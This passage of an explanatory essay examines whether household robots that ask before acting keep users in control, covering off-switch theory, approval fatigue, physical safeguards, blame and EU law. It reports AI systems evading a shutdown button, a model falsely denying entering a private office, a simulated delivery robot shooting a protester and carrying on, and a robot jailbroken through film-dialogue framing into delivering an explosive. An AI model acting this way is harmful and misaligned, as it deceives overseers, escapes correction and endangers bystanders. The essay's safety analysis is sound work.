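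Carey then changes the design so that the system must obey a shutdown order whatever it calculates, and the person can now get an average of 0.9 from it. But in a third version the system can take a route on which the button doesn't work, and the losses return. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button" and would rather rely on one small, carefully verified component than on every part of the system's beliefs being right.

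Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that, in their game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from that source, and then decide for itself. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot of this type will shut down when it should under four conditions, including that the robot can bring about its own shutdown, that the person doesn't ask for a shutdown unnecessarily, and that the robot knows what the person has observed. A robot will often fail to meet this last condition when its owner is in another room.

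### The argument in four premises

The game explains why an agent might want to ask. To conclude that a household robot's questions keep its user in control, one has to assume four things about the robot and the user:

1. The robot notices that it should ask.
2. It describes the situation truthfully.
3. The person can judge the matter in the time available.
4. The robot waits for the answer and obeys it.

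All four have to hold on the same occasion. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, they would all hold about 66% of the time.

### Noticing that there is something to ask

A robot that misreads its surroundings may not ask a question when it should. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the written tests. They did much worse when controlling the robot, and often failed to understand their surroundings. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

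Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the experiments to bring out failures and warn that the results do not reflect real-world rates. The 30% comes from one model in one situation and is not the chance that a household robot will hand a child a knife. The contrast between the written and simulated versions is more useful here, because it shows that a model can recognise the danger when it reads about a toddler and a knife, yet still go ahead when it has to notice them for itself. A designer who tests in writing whether a model would ask first may therefore get a reassuring result that does not hold for the robot.

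Other robot tests suggest that models don't reliably stop even when the danger is plain. Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, reports on RoboHarm, a benchmark that the group Robocurve published in September 2026. Three AI systems controlled physical two-armed robots and were repeatedly ordered to carry out five deliberately hazardous tasks. They explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the trials were evenly divided among models and tasks, that model refused that task every time, and the other 280 trials produced two refusals.

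These are counts of refusals, and a robot might consult somebody without refusing. Consulting would have helped little here, because a robot usually asks the person who gave the order, and someone who has just told it to do something dangerous can answer "yes". Asking protects the user's control over the robot but does not protect anyone else in the room.

Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, put models in charge of a simulated delivery robot that met an unexpected situation on its way. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs, then continued the delivery. In a scene where a man was beating a worker, Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

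The counts cover only shootings, so they do not show whether the three models that held their fire called for help, waited or drove on. The evidence that bears on oversight is GPT-5.6's behaviour after the shot. By any ordinary standard, a robot that has just shot someone should stop and report it, but the model treated the delivery as a task it still had to finish. The models also differed, so there is no general answer to whether "AI" notices when it should stop. A buyer would have to know how the particular model, and perhaps the particular version, behaves.

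### Describing the situation truthfully

In the same study as the knife, Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had. Their warning about real-world rates applies here too. "Knew or suspected" could mean anything from telling a flat lie to being unsure which room it had been in and giving the more convenient answer. Either way, the person has a false record of where the robot has been and cannot correct an entry they don't know about.

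The finding is about denials, but a user who gets a question from a robot in another room relies on the same sort of report. If the robot asks, "The box is full of old newspapers; shall I throw it away?", the user will usually say yes. If there are letters under the newspapers, the user has agreed to throw them away without having had the chance to consider it.

A robot can also mislead without saying anything false. Garber and colleagues examine users who decide without considering why the robot consulted them, and prove that giving such a user more information can make the joint outcome worse. Even a robot that aimed only for the best joint outcome could therefore have a reason to withhold information from the user. This result is theoretical and doesn't show that any existing robot does this.

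One remedy is to show the user something the model did not write, such as the camera views in Thea's questions. These would be a stronger check if a fixed program attached the images every time, because a model that chooses the image can choose one that supports what it wrote. Even then, a photograph taken from above the newspapers would not show the letters.

### A person who can judge in time

Even an honest, well-timed question is useful only to the extent that the person pays attention to it, and some of Fong and colleagues' drivers soon tired of doing so. People who face frequent requests can start approving them without reading them, which is often called approval fatigue. In the off-switch example, the user who approves everything may have started out as the user who judged correctly.

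Suppose that the user reads a share v of the requests properly and approves the rest without looking. Asking about the box is then worth

7v + 1 × (1 − v) − question cost = 1 + 6v − question cost.

A user who reads half of the requests gets a value of 4, minus the burden of being asked. If that burden is 1 and the user reads fewer than one request in six, the questions do more harm than good.

Fatigue is most likely, and also hard to detect, when "no" is rarely the right answer. If 99 of every 100 boxes contain rubbish, an attentive user and a careless one will approve almost the same requests. The designers could tell them apart by occasionally inserting a request that should be refused and counting how often each user approves it. They could also have the robot ask fewer routine questions, so that a question signals something unusual. That relies more on the robot's ability to notice what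 is unusual, which the knife and toddler cases give reason to doubt.

Batching requests reduces interruptions but encourages users to tap "approve all" once. If requests have a time limit and the robot goes ahead when nobody replies, it is only notifying the user, not asking for permission.

The difficulty grows when one person supervises many robots. An operator in charge of 40 robots would spend the whole hour answering questions if each robot asked three an hour and each answer took half a minute. If a problem then affected all the robots at once and tripled their questions, the operator would be two hours of work behind after the first hour. Averages from quiet days don't reflect this risk, because robots that share a city or a design tend to get stuck at the same time.

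In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, said its cars are designed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. The cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies contributed to congestion.

Waymo's cars are answered by remote staff rather than by their passengers. Answering is part of the staff's job, and they still fell behind. The passengers had no say in what the staff confirmed, so a company can keep people involved in a robot's decisions while leaving the person sitting in it with little control. Someone at home may have only one robot to answer, but has no working hours set aside for it.

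Some decisions leave no time for a question. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* (June 2026) gives the example of a robot pouring boiling water from a kettle. The tilt and flow are the same whether the water goes into a mug or onto a child's hand. If a child reaches out during the pour, the robot has to stop by itself, because asking first would take too long to prevent the burn.

### Waiting for the answer and obeying it

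"The Off-Switch Game," by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, explains why a robot might choose to announce an action and wait for a person's reply, but it assumes that the robot will then comply. A physical robot has to both wait for the reply and comply with it.

eWeek's *Glimpse Into the Chaotic Mind of an AI-Powered Vacuum* describes a 2025 experiment in which language models controlled a robot that had to "pass the butter". The researchers found that the robots struggled with social cues such as waiting for confirmation. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed the whole task 40% of the time, compared with an average of 95% for people operating the robot. Current models are well ahead of those tested and may no longer have this weakness, but the experiment shows that a robot can deliver its message correctly and still leave before anybody has responded.

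A robot that does whatever a reply tells it is safe only if the reply comes from the right person, and a robot in a shared house may hear replies from a visitor, a child or a television. In April 2026, *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, from the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory, GRASP Lab, described a case in which researchers got a chatbot-controlled robot to deliver an explosive device by presenting the instructions as film dialogue, even though the manufacturer had built in protections against harmful orders.

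The robot also has to keep obeying the user after the first answer. Someone who agrees to have the spare room cleared may want to withdraw that approval when they see what the robot is removing. If the robot treats the approval as final, the person loses control once they have answered.

### Safeguards that do not wait for the agent

Each of these premises depends at some point on the robot doing the right thing. Other safeguards depend on it less.

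| Safeguard | What sets it off | What has to work | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question the robot chooses to ask | The robot's own judgement | All four premises | Anything the robot doesn't recognise as a problem |
| A lock that opens only with permission | A fixed rule, whenever the robot attempts a listed action | The list, the lock and the person's attention | Harmful actions that nobody put on the list |
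| A stop button | A person who sees trouble | The button, and someone close enough and quick enough to use it | Whatever happens unseen or too fast |
| A physical limit | The robot reaching the limit | The sensor, motor or barrier | Harm within the limit |

Oxford Martin School recommends safeguards that don't require the AI to be right, such as zones around people that the robot cannot enter and an emergency brake. Popular AI draws the same lesson from RoboHarm, calling a model's refusals "a weak physical safety boundary". In the GRASP Lab article, Alexander Robey, who led the research on manipulated robots, says that people will have to go well beyond current efforts to align AI systems before such robots are safe for people.

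A limit can do much of the work of a question. Suppose that the robot clearing the spare room can carry boxes only as far as the garage, from which the user can fetch back anything they want. A mistake now costs 2 rather than 20. The user has to take the rubbish to the tip, so a correct decision is worth 9 rather than 10. Acting without asking is worth

0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 2 = 5.7,

the same as letting the robot go to the tip after asking somebody who errs a tenth of the time. A perfect judge would add only another 0.6. Limits that make mistakes reversible therefore also reduce the number of questions worth asking, which helps to keep the remaining ones from becoming a nuisance.

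The figures are invented, and many jobs have no garage. A robot that cannot come near people cannot hand anyone a cup. A locked door would have kept Fable 5.1 out of the private office, but a cap on speed or force would not. Limits can rule out whole classes of physical harm, but they are a poor way to make a robot follow a particular person's wishes, since no sensor can detect which of two similar boxes holds somebody's letters.

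A person can press a stop button without being asked, and for reasons the robot has no information about. But someone has to be watching, and much of a household robot's appeal is that it can work unsupervised. Carey's warning about systems that find a way around the button applies to buttons that work through the robot's software. A switch that cuts power to the motors is harder to get around, but using it may make the robot drop whatever it is holding.

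A permission lock removes the robot's discretion over when to ask. For example, a drawer of private papers stays shut until a separate program that controls the latch receives the owner's approval. Thea has a mandatory check of this sort for collisions, but lets the model decide whether to ask before touching somebody's belongings. With a lock on the drawer, the owner would decide whether it opens, even if the model misjudged the situation or was sure it knew the owner's answer. The owner would still have to read the request before approving it.

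## Who is responsible after the person has answered

If an owner approves a robot's request and the resulting action starts a kitchen fire, the owner's approval matters more for some kinds of responsibility than for others.

Causal responsibility means having helped cause something, as a frayed cable might help cause a fire. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or credit, which usually depends on what a person knew or should have known and how much control they had. Legal responsibility is what a court or regulator can enforce, such as a duty to pay compensation. Different parties can bear these responsibilities. A robot can cause a fire but has no money to pay compensation, and a company may owe compensation even if none of its staff were morally at fault.

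### What a "yes" covers

Suppose a robot is making dinner while its owner is in the next room. It asks, "Shall I put this on the stove?" but doesn't mention that the soup is in a plastic tub. The owner says yes. The robot sets the tub on a hot ring, and the plastic melts and catches fire.

A simple argument for holding the owner responsible is that the robot asked and the owner, who was free to refuse, agreed. People routinely reason this way about each other. If a decorator asks a client to confirm a bright orange paint and the client does, the client cannot fairly complain about the colour.

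The argument is right that the owner is causally responsible, since a "no" would have prevented the fire. But so is whoever designed the question, because the owner would presumably have refused if the robot had mentioned the plastic. Blaming the owner also requires that they agreed to what the robot actually did. Unlike the decorator's client, who had seen the orange, the robot's owner agreed to heat some soup, probably picturing a saucepan, and the robot said only "this", without mentioning the plastic. The owner may still deserve some blame if they had filled the tub an hour earlier or could see it from the doorway.

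### Changing the question, the time and the person

If the robot asks, "Shall I put this plastic tub on the stove?", an adult owner who says yes knows that the tub is plastic and takes on much more of the blame. The owner may still have an excuse, because a practical question implies that the robot is willing to act, as Jackson and Williams argued, and the owner might therefore assume that the tub is heatproof. The owner loses that excuse if the robot says, "This tub is plastic and will probably melt. Shall I heat it anyway?" Even then, the maker has built a robot that will start a fire if its user approves, and a neighbour whose flat burns did not consent to the risk.

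Responsibility also depends on what information the robot had. If its software had classified the tub as plastic and the question left this out, the fault lies in how the maker turns information into questions. If the software could not identify the material, the robot should have said so in its question so that the owner could go and look. Sometimes nobody could have foreseen the danger. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) asks who, "if anyone", is morally responsible in such cases. The answer may be no one, even if somebody still has to pay for the damage.

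Suppose the robot gives the owner three seconds to reply. The owner can refuse but has no time to find out why they should. The maker is more responsible for the result if it set that limit without good reason. An owner who had ten minutes and did not bother to check would bear more of the responsibility themselves. Approval fatigue complicates this, because the maker helped decide how many questions the owner would get.

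The person who answers also needs the authority to do so, which requires both the right to decide and the ability to judge. Owners may risk their own soup, but not the neighbour's flat. A guest may know that plastic melts but has no right to take risks with somebody else's kitchen unless the owner has allowed it. A six-year-old who answers "yes" has neither the right nor the judgement, so responsibility returns to the maker if the robot accepts an answer from any voice, or to the owner if they knowingly switched off a setting that would have excluded the child.

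If nobody answers and the robot heats the tub after thirty seconds, nobody has agreed to it, so responsibility has not passed to the user. The robot should leave the tub on the counter. But waiting is not always safe. If the tub is already on a lit ring and the robot asks, "Shall I turn this off?", it should turn off the ring when no reply comes. Somebody, usually the maker, has to decide in advance what the robot does after each kind of unanswered question, and is responsible for the foreseeable results.

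### The moral crumple zone

In practice, blame may not follow these distinctions. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how it can fall on the person nearest to an automated system when the system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

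One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in one of the tanks, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Managers had also not fixed a recurring problem with clogged filters. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

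Elish finds a similar pattern after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and the factory-installed automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Soon after the crash, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down.

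The closest example to a robot's question is a feature Tesla proposed in 2015, in which the car would change lanes by itself only after the driver approved the move with the turn signal. Using the signal records a human decision, but it gives the driver real control only if they have checked the next lane. Similarly, answering "yes" about the tub gives the owner control only if they know what is in the robot's gripper.

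Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and lawsuits and press reports focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had also assigned fault to the manufacturer. Someone who has answered a robot's question is more exposed to blame than those technicians, because that person had a chance to stop the robot and everyone can learn on the day of the fire that they said yes.

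Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they do not show how often operators get undeserved blame. The article is about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in the same way, but objects that "human error" generally refers to the operator's mistakes and not the designer's.

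Defenders of the transfer argument can reply that users must bear some responsibility for what they approve. Someone who wants the right to decide what happens in their kitchen cannot hold the maker responsible for every bad decision. If makers always took the blame, users would have less reason to read the questions, and makers would have more reason to build robots that refuse anything unusual. This is a good objection to excusing users altogether, but Elish's argument does not require that. Users can be responsible for what they knew or could easily have checked, and makers for what the question concealed.

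### Experiments on who gets the blame

There is some experimental evidence that people can escape blame by using machines, the opposite of what the crumple zone would suggest. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021), 149 people at a German university solved logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was another participant for one group and a program for the other, and the researchers set the program's error rate to match the participants'. People then decided how much to add to or deduct from the chooser's pay in each possible outcome, up to 40 units (four euros) either way.

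The table shows the average amount they added when the result was bad.

| Type of delegate | Chooser's own work failed | Delegate's work failed |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 7.29 | 8.26 |
| Machine | 8.53 | 12.96 |

After a failure, people who had delegated to the machine did better than people who had relied on their own work (p = 0.041), but the difference for people who had delegated to another person was not statistically significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to machines but not to other people.

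The evidence for that contrast is weak. The direct comparison is between 12.96 for those who delegated to a machine and 8.26 for those who delegated to a person. The amounts varied so widely that this gap is only about 1.2 standard errors, which chance would often produce. The amounts were also small, and people on average rewarded even the failures. Participants did not seem to expect any protection from blame, since they did not delegate to the machine significantly more often.

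In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) recruited 555 people online to read about a repairman in a coal mine. A runaway train would kill four miners unless he diverted it to a side track, where it would kill one. He asked a human or robot assistant what to do, and the participants rated from 0 to 10 how much blame the assistant deserved for its advice.

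Robots received more blame than humans. For advising the repairman not to divert the train, the robot's average blame rating was 5.26 and the human's was 3.39. For advising him to divert it, the averages were 4.16 and 3.30, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Starr and colleagues calculated these averages after excluding 38.9% of the participants who read about a robot, because those participants did not think a robot could deserve blame. They also excluded people who rejected other premises of the study, which left 71 to 77 people in each of the four groups. If the excluded 38.9% had all assigned zero blame, the robots' overall average would fall from about 4.7 to roughly 2.9, below the human advisers' 3.3. The study therefore shows that people who are willing to blame a robot may blame it heavily, but it does not show that the public as a whole blames robots more than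 it blames humans.

*Who is responsible?* is a philosophical paper on robot errors and social identity, with no new data. Stedtler and Leventi (2025) argue that blame depends on social expectations as well as conduct. If people expect women to be helpers, they may blame a woman who does not help a struggling robot but praise a man who does. They also warn that a robot can seem like an independent agent, which makes it easier to overlook the manufacturer or designer who should often take the blame.

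None of these three studies covers a robot that hands a decision to its user. In Feier and colleagues' experiment, the person hands the task to the machine, and in Starr and colleagues', the person asks the robot for advice. Stedtler and Leventi's argument covers requests for help, but they do not test how people assign blame for the answer.

Stedtler and Leventi review some earlier experiments that are closer to this question. In Furlough and colleagues' experiment, people gave a robot almost as much blame as a human partner when the researchers presented it as autonomous, but only about as much as environmental factors when they presented it as non-autonomous. A robot that asks before acting may seem less autonomous, which could shift blame to the user, though the experiment did not test this. In Groom and colleagues' experiment, people preferred robots that blamed themselves for mistakes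 to robots that blamed the person or the team, so they would probably dislike a robot that blamed the fire on its user's answer.

Researchers could test this directly by keeping the fire the same and varying whether the robot acted alone, asked about "this", or asked about "this plastic tub". Participants would divide the blame among the owner, the robot and the maker. If the owner's share rose sharply even when the robot asked only about "this", without mentioning the plastic, that would be evidence of a moral crumple zone in the home.

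### What a log could show

To assign responsibility for a real fire, an investigator would need to know what the robot asked and what information it had at the time. Kunze, Gunes and colleagues propose an "ethical black box", modelled on aircraft flight recorders, in *Towards Explainable and Trustworthy Collaborative Robots through Embodied Question Answering*. It records what the robot observed and did, including its conversations, for use after an accident. The recorder is passive and makes no ethical decisions. Its proponents call it "ethical" because they think deploying a robot without one would be irresponsible.

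Kunze and colleagues propose letting investigators question a robot's records in ordinary language. In their hypothetical example, a robot arm has injured somebody. The investigator asks about that morning and learns that the arm was working alone, that somebody entered the workspace at 10:29 and that the arm registered unusual forces at 10:34.

For the stove fire, an entry recording only the question and the "yes" would make the owner look responsible. A more useful record would include:

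- the exact words the owner heard and any picture the robot showed
- what the software had concluded about the tub's material, and how confident it was
- who answered, and how the robot identified them
- when the robot asked, when the answer came, and what the robot would have done without one
- what the robot did next

If the log shows that the software had classified the tub as plastic with 91% confidence two seconds before it asked about "this", the maker could no longer argue that the owner had as much information as the robot. If the log shows instead that the robot mentioned the plastic and the owner replied after a minute, the maker has a much better defence. Forty earlier approvals in a row, each within a second, would suggest that the owner had stopped reading the requests and that the maker had enough information to notice.

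The log has to record what happened as it happens, because an account the model writes afterwards could be as unreliable as the denials in Bhamidipaty and colleagues' simulations. Kunze and colleagues acknowledge that even if the data their system stores are correct, it is hard to guarantee that the language model reasons from them properly. An investigator should therefore be able to check the model's answers against the original recordings. Kunze and colleagues also leave the problem of privacy open. It is especially serious in a home, where a recorder that captures every answer would also capture a good deal of family life.

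### European law in December 2026

Three sets of European Union rules bear on the stove fire, but on 5 December 2026 their main requirements did not yet apply to a newly sold household robot. The new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the compliance firm IBF Solutions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight.

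| Rules | Application date |
|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14, for the high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14, for high-risk AI in products directly covered through Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| New machinery requirements reflecting the AI Act's high-risk rules | By 2 August 2028 |

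**Human oversight.** The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to override the system and stop it in a safe state.

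A robot that asks before acting meets only part of this. The owner could refuse to have the soup heated, but could not interpret the question correctly without knowing about the plastic. Article 14 does not transfer the provider's duties to a person who says yes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists other requirements that apply in addition to oversight, including risk management, accuracy and robustness. A maker cannot compensate for software that fails those requirements by having the robot ask a question.

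**Machinery.** Article 14 of the AI Act will not apply directly to robots that count as machinery, because the European Union moved machinery to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk rules have no direct effect. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes that regulation as now the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. Makers know the deadline for these requirements but will not know the exact wording until the Commission adopts them.

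A home robot may not count as machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under either of two directives on electrical and radio equipment. Its definitions do not include "household appliance", so it is unclear whether the exclusion covers a robot that cooks, tidies and carries boxes. The same robot sold for use in a restaurant would be harder to exclude. An excluded robot could still come under Article 14 through another product law.

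The classification also depends on what the question is for. Under the 2026 amendments, an AI component has a safety function if the maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if the maker intends it solely for user assistance or convenience. Presenting a question such as "Shall I put this on the stove?" as a convenience may not be enough to avoid classification as a safety component, because the definition also includes anything whose failure endangers people or property. It would also be awkward for a maker who sold the question as a convenience to rely on it as a safeguard after a fire. If the robot's questions do serve safety and its software keeps changing through machine learning, an outside body may have to assess that software under a category listed in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*.

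**Compensation.** The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) can require manufacturers and other businesses to compensate a person for damage caused by a defective product. Compensation in the stove case would therefore depend mainly on whether the robot was defective, and a robot that heats plastic after asking an uninformative question might well be. The owner's "yes" does not settle this, and the person burned may be a guest who never heard the question.

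If the owner is injured, the maker might argue that the owner was careless to agree. This would be a fairly strong argument if the robot had warned that the tub would melt, and a weak one if it had asked only about "this". The result could vary between countries because the directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026 according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Robots on the market by that date remain under the older liability rules, even if the fire happens years later.
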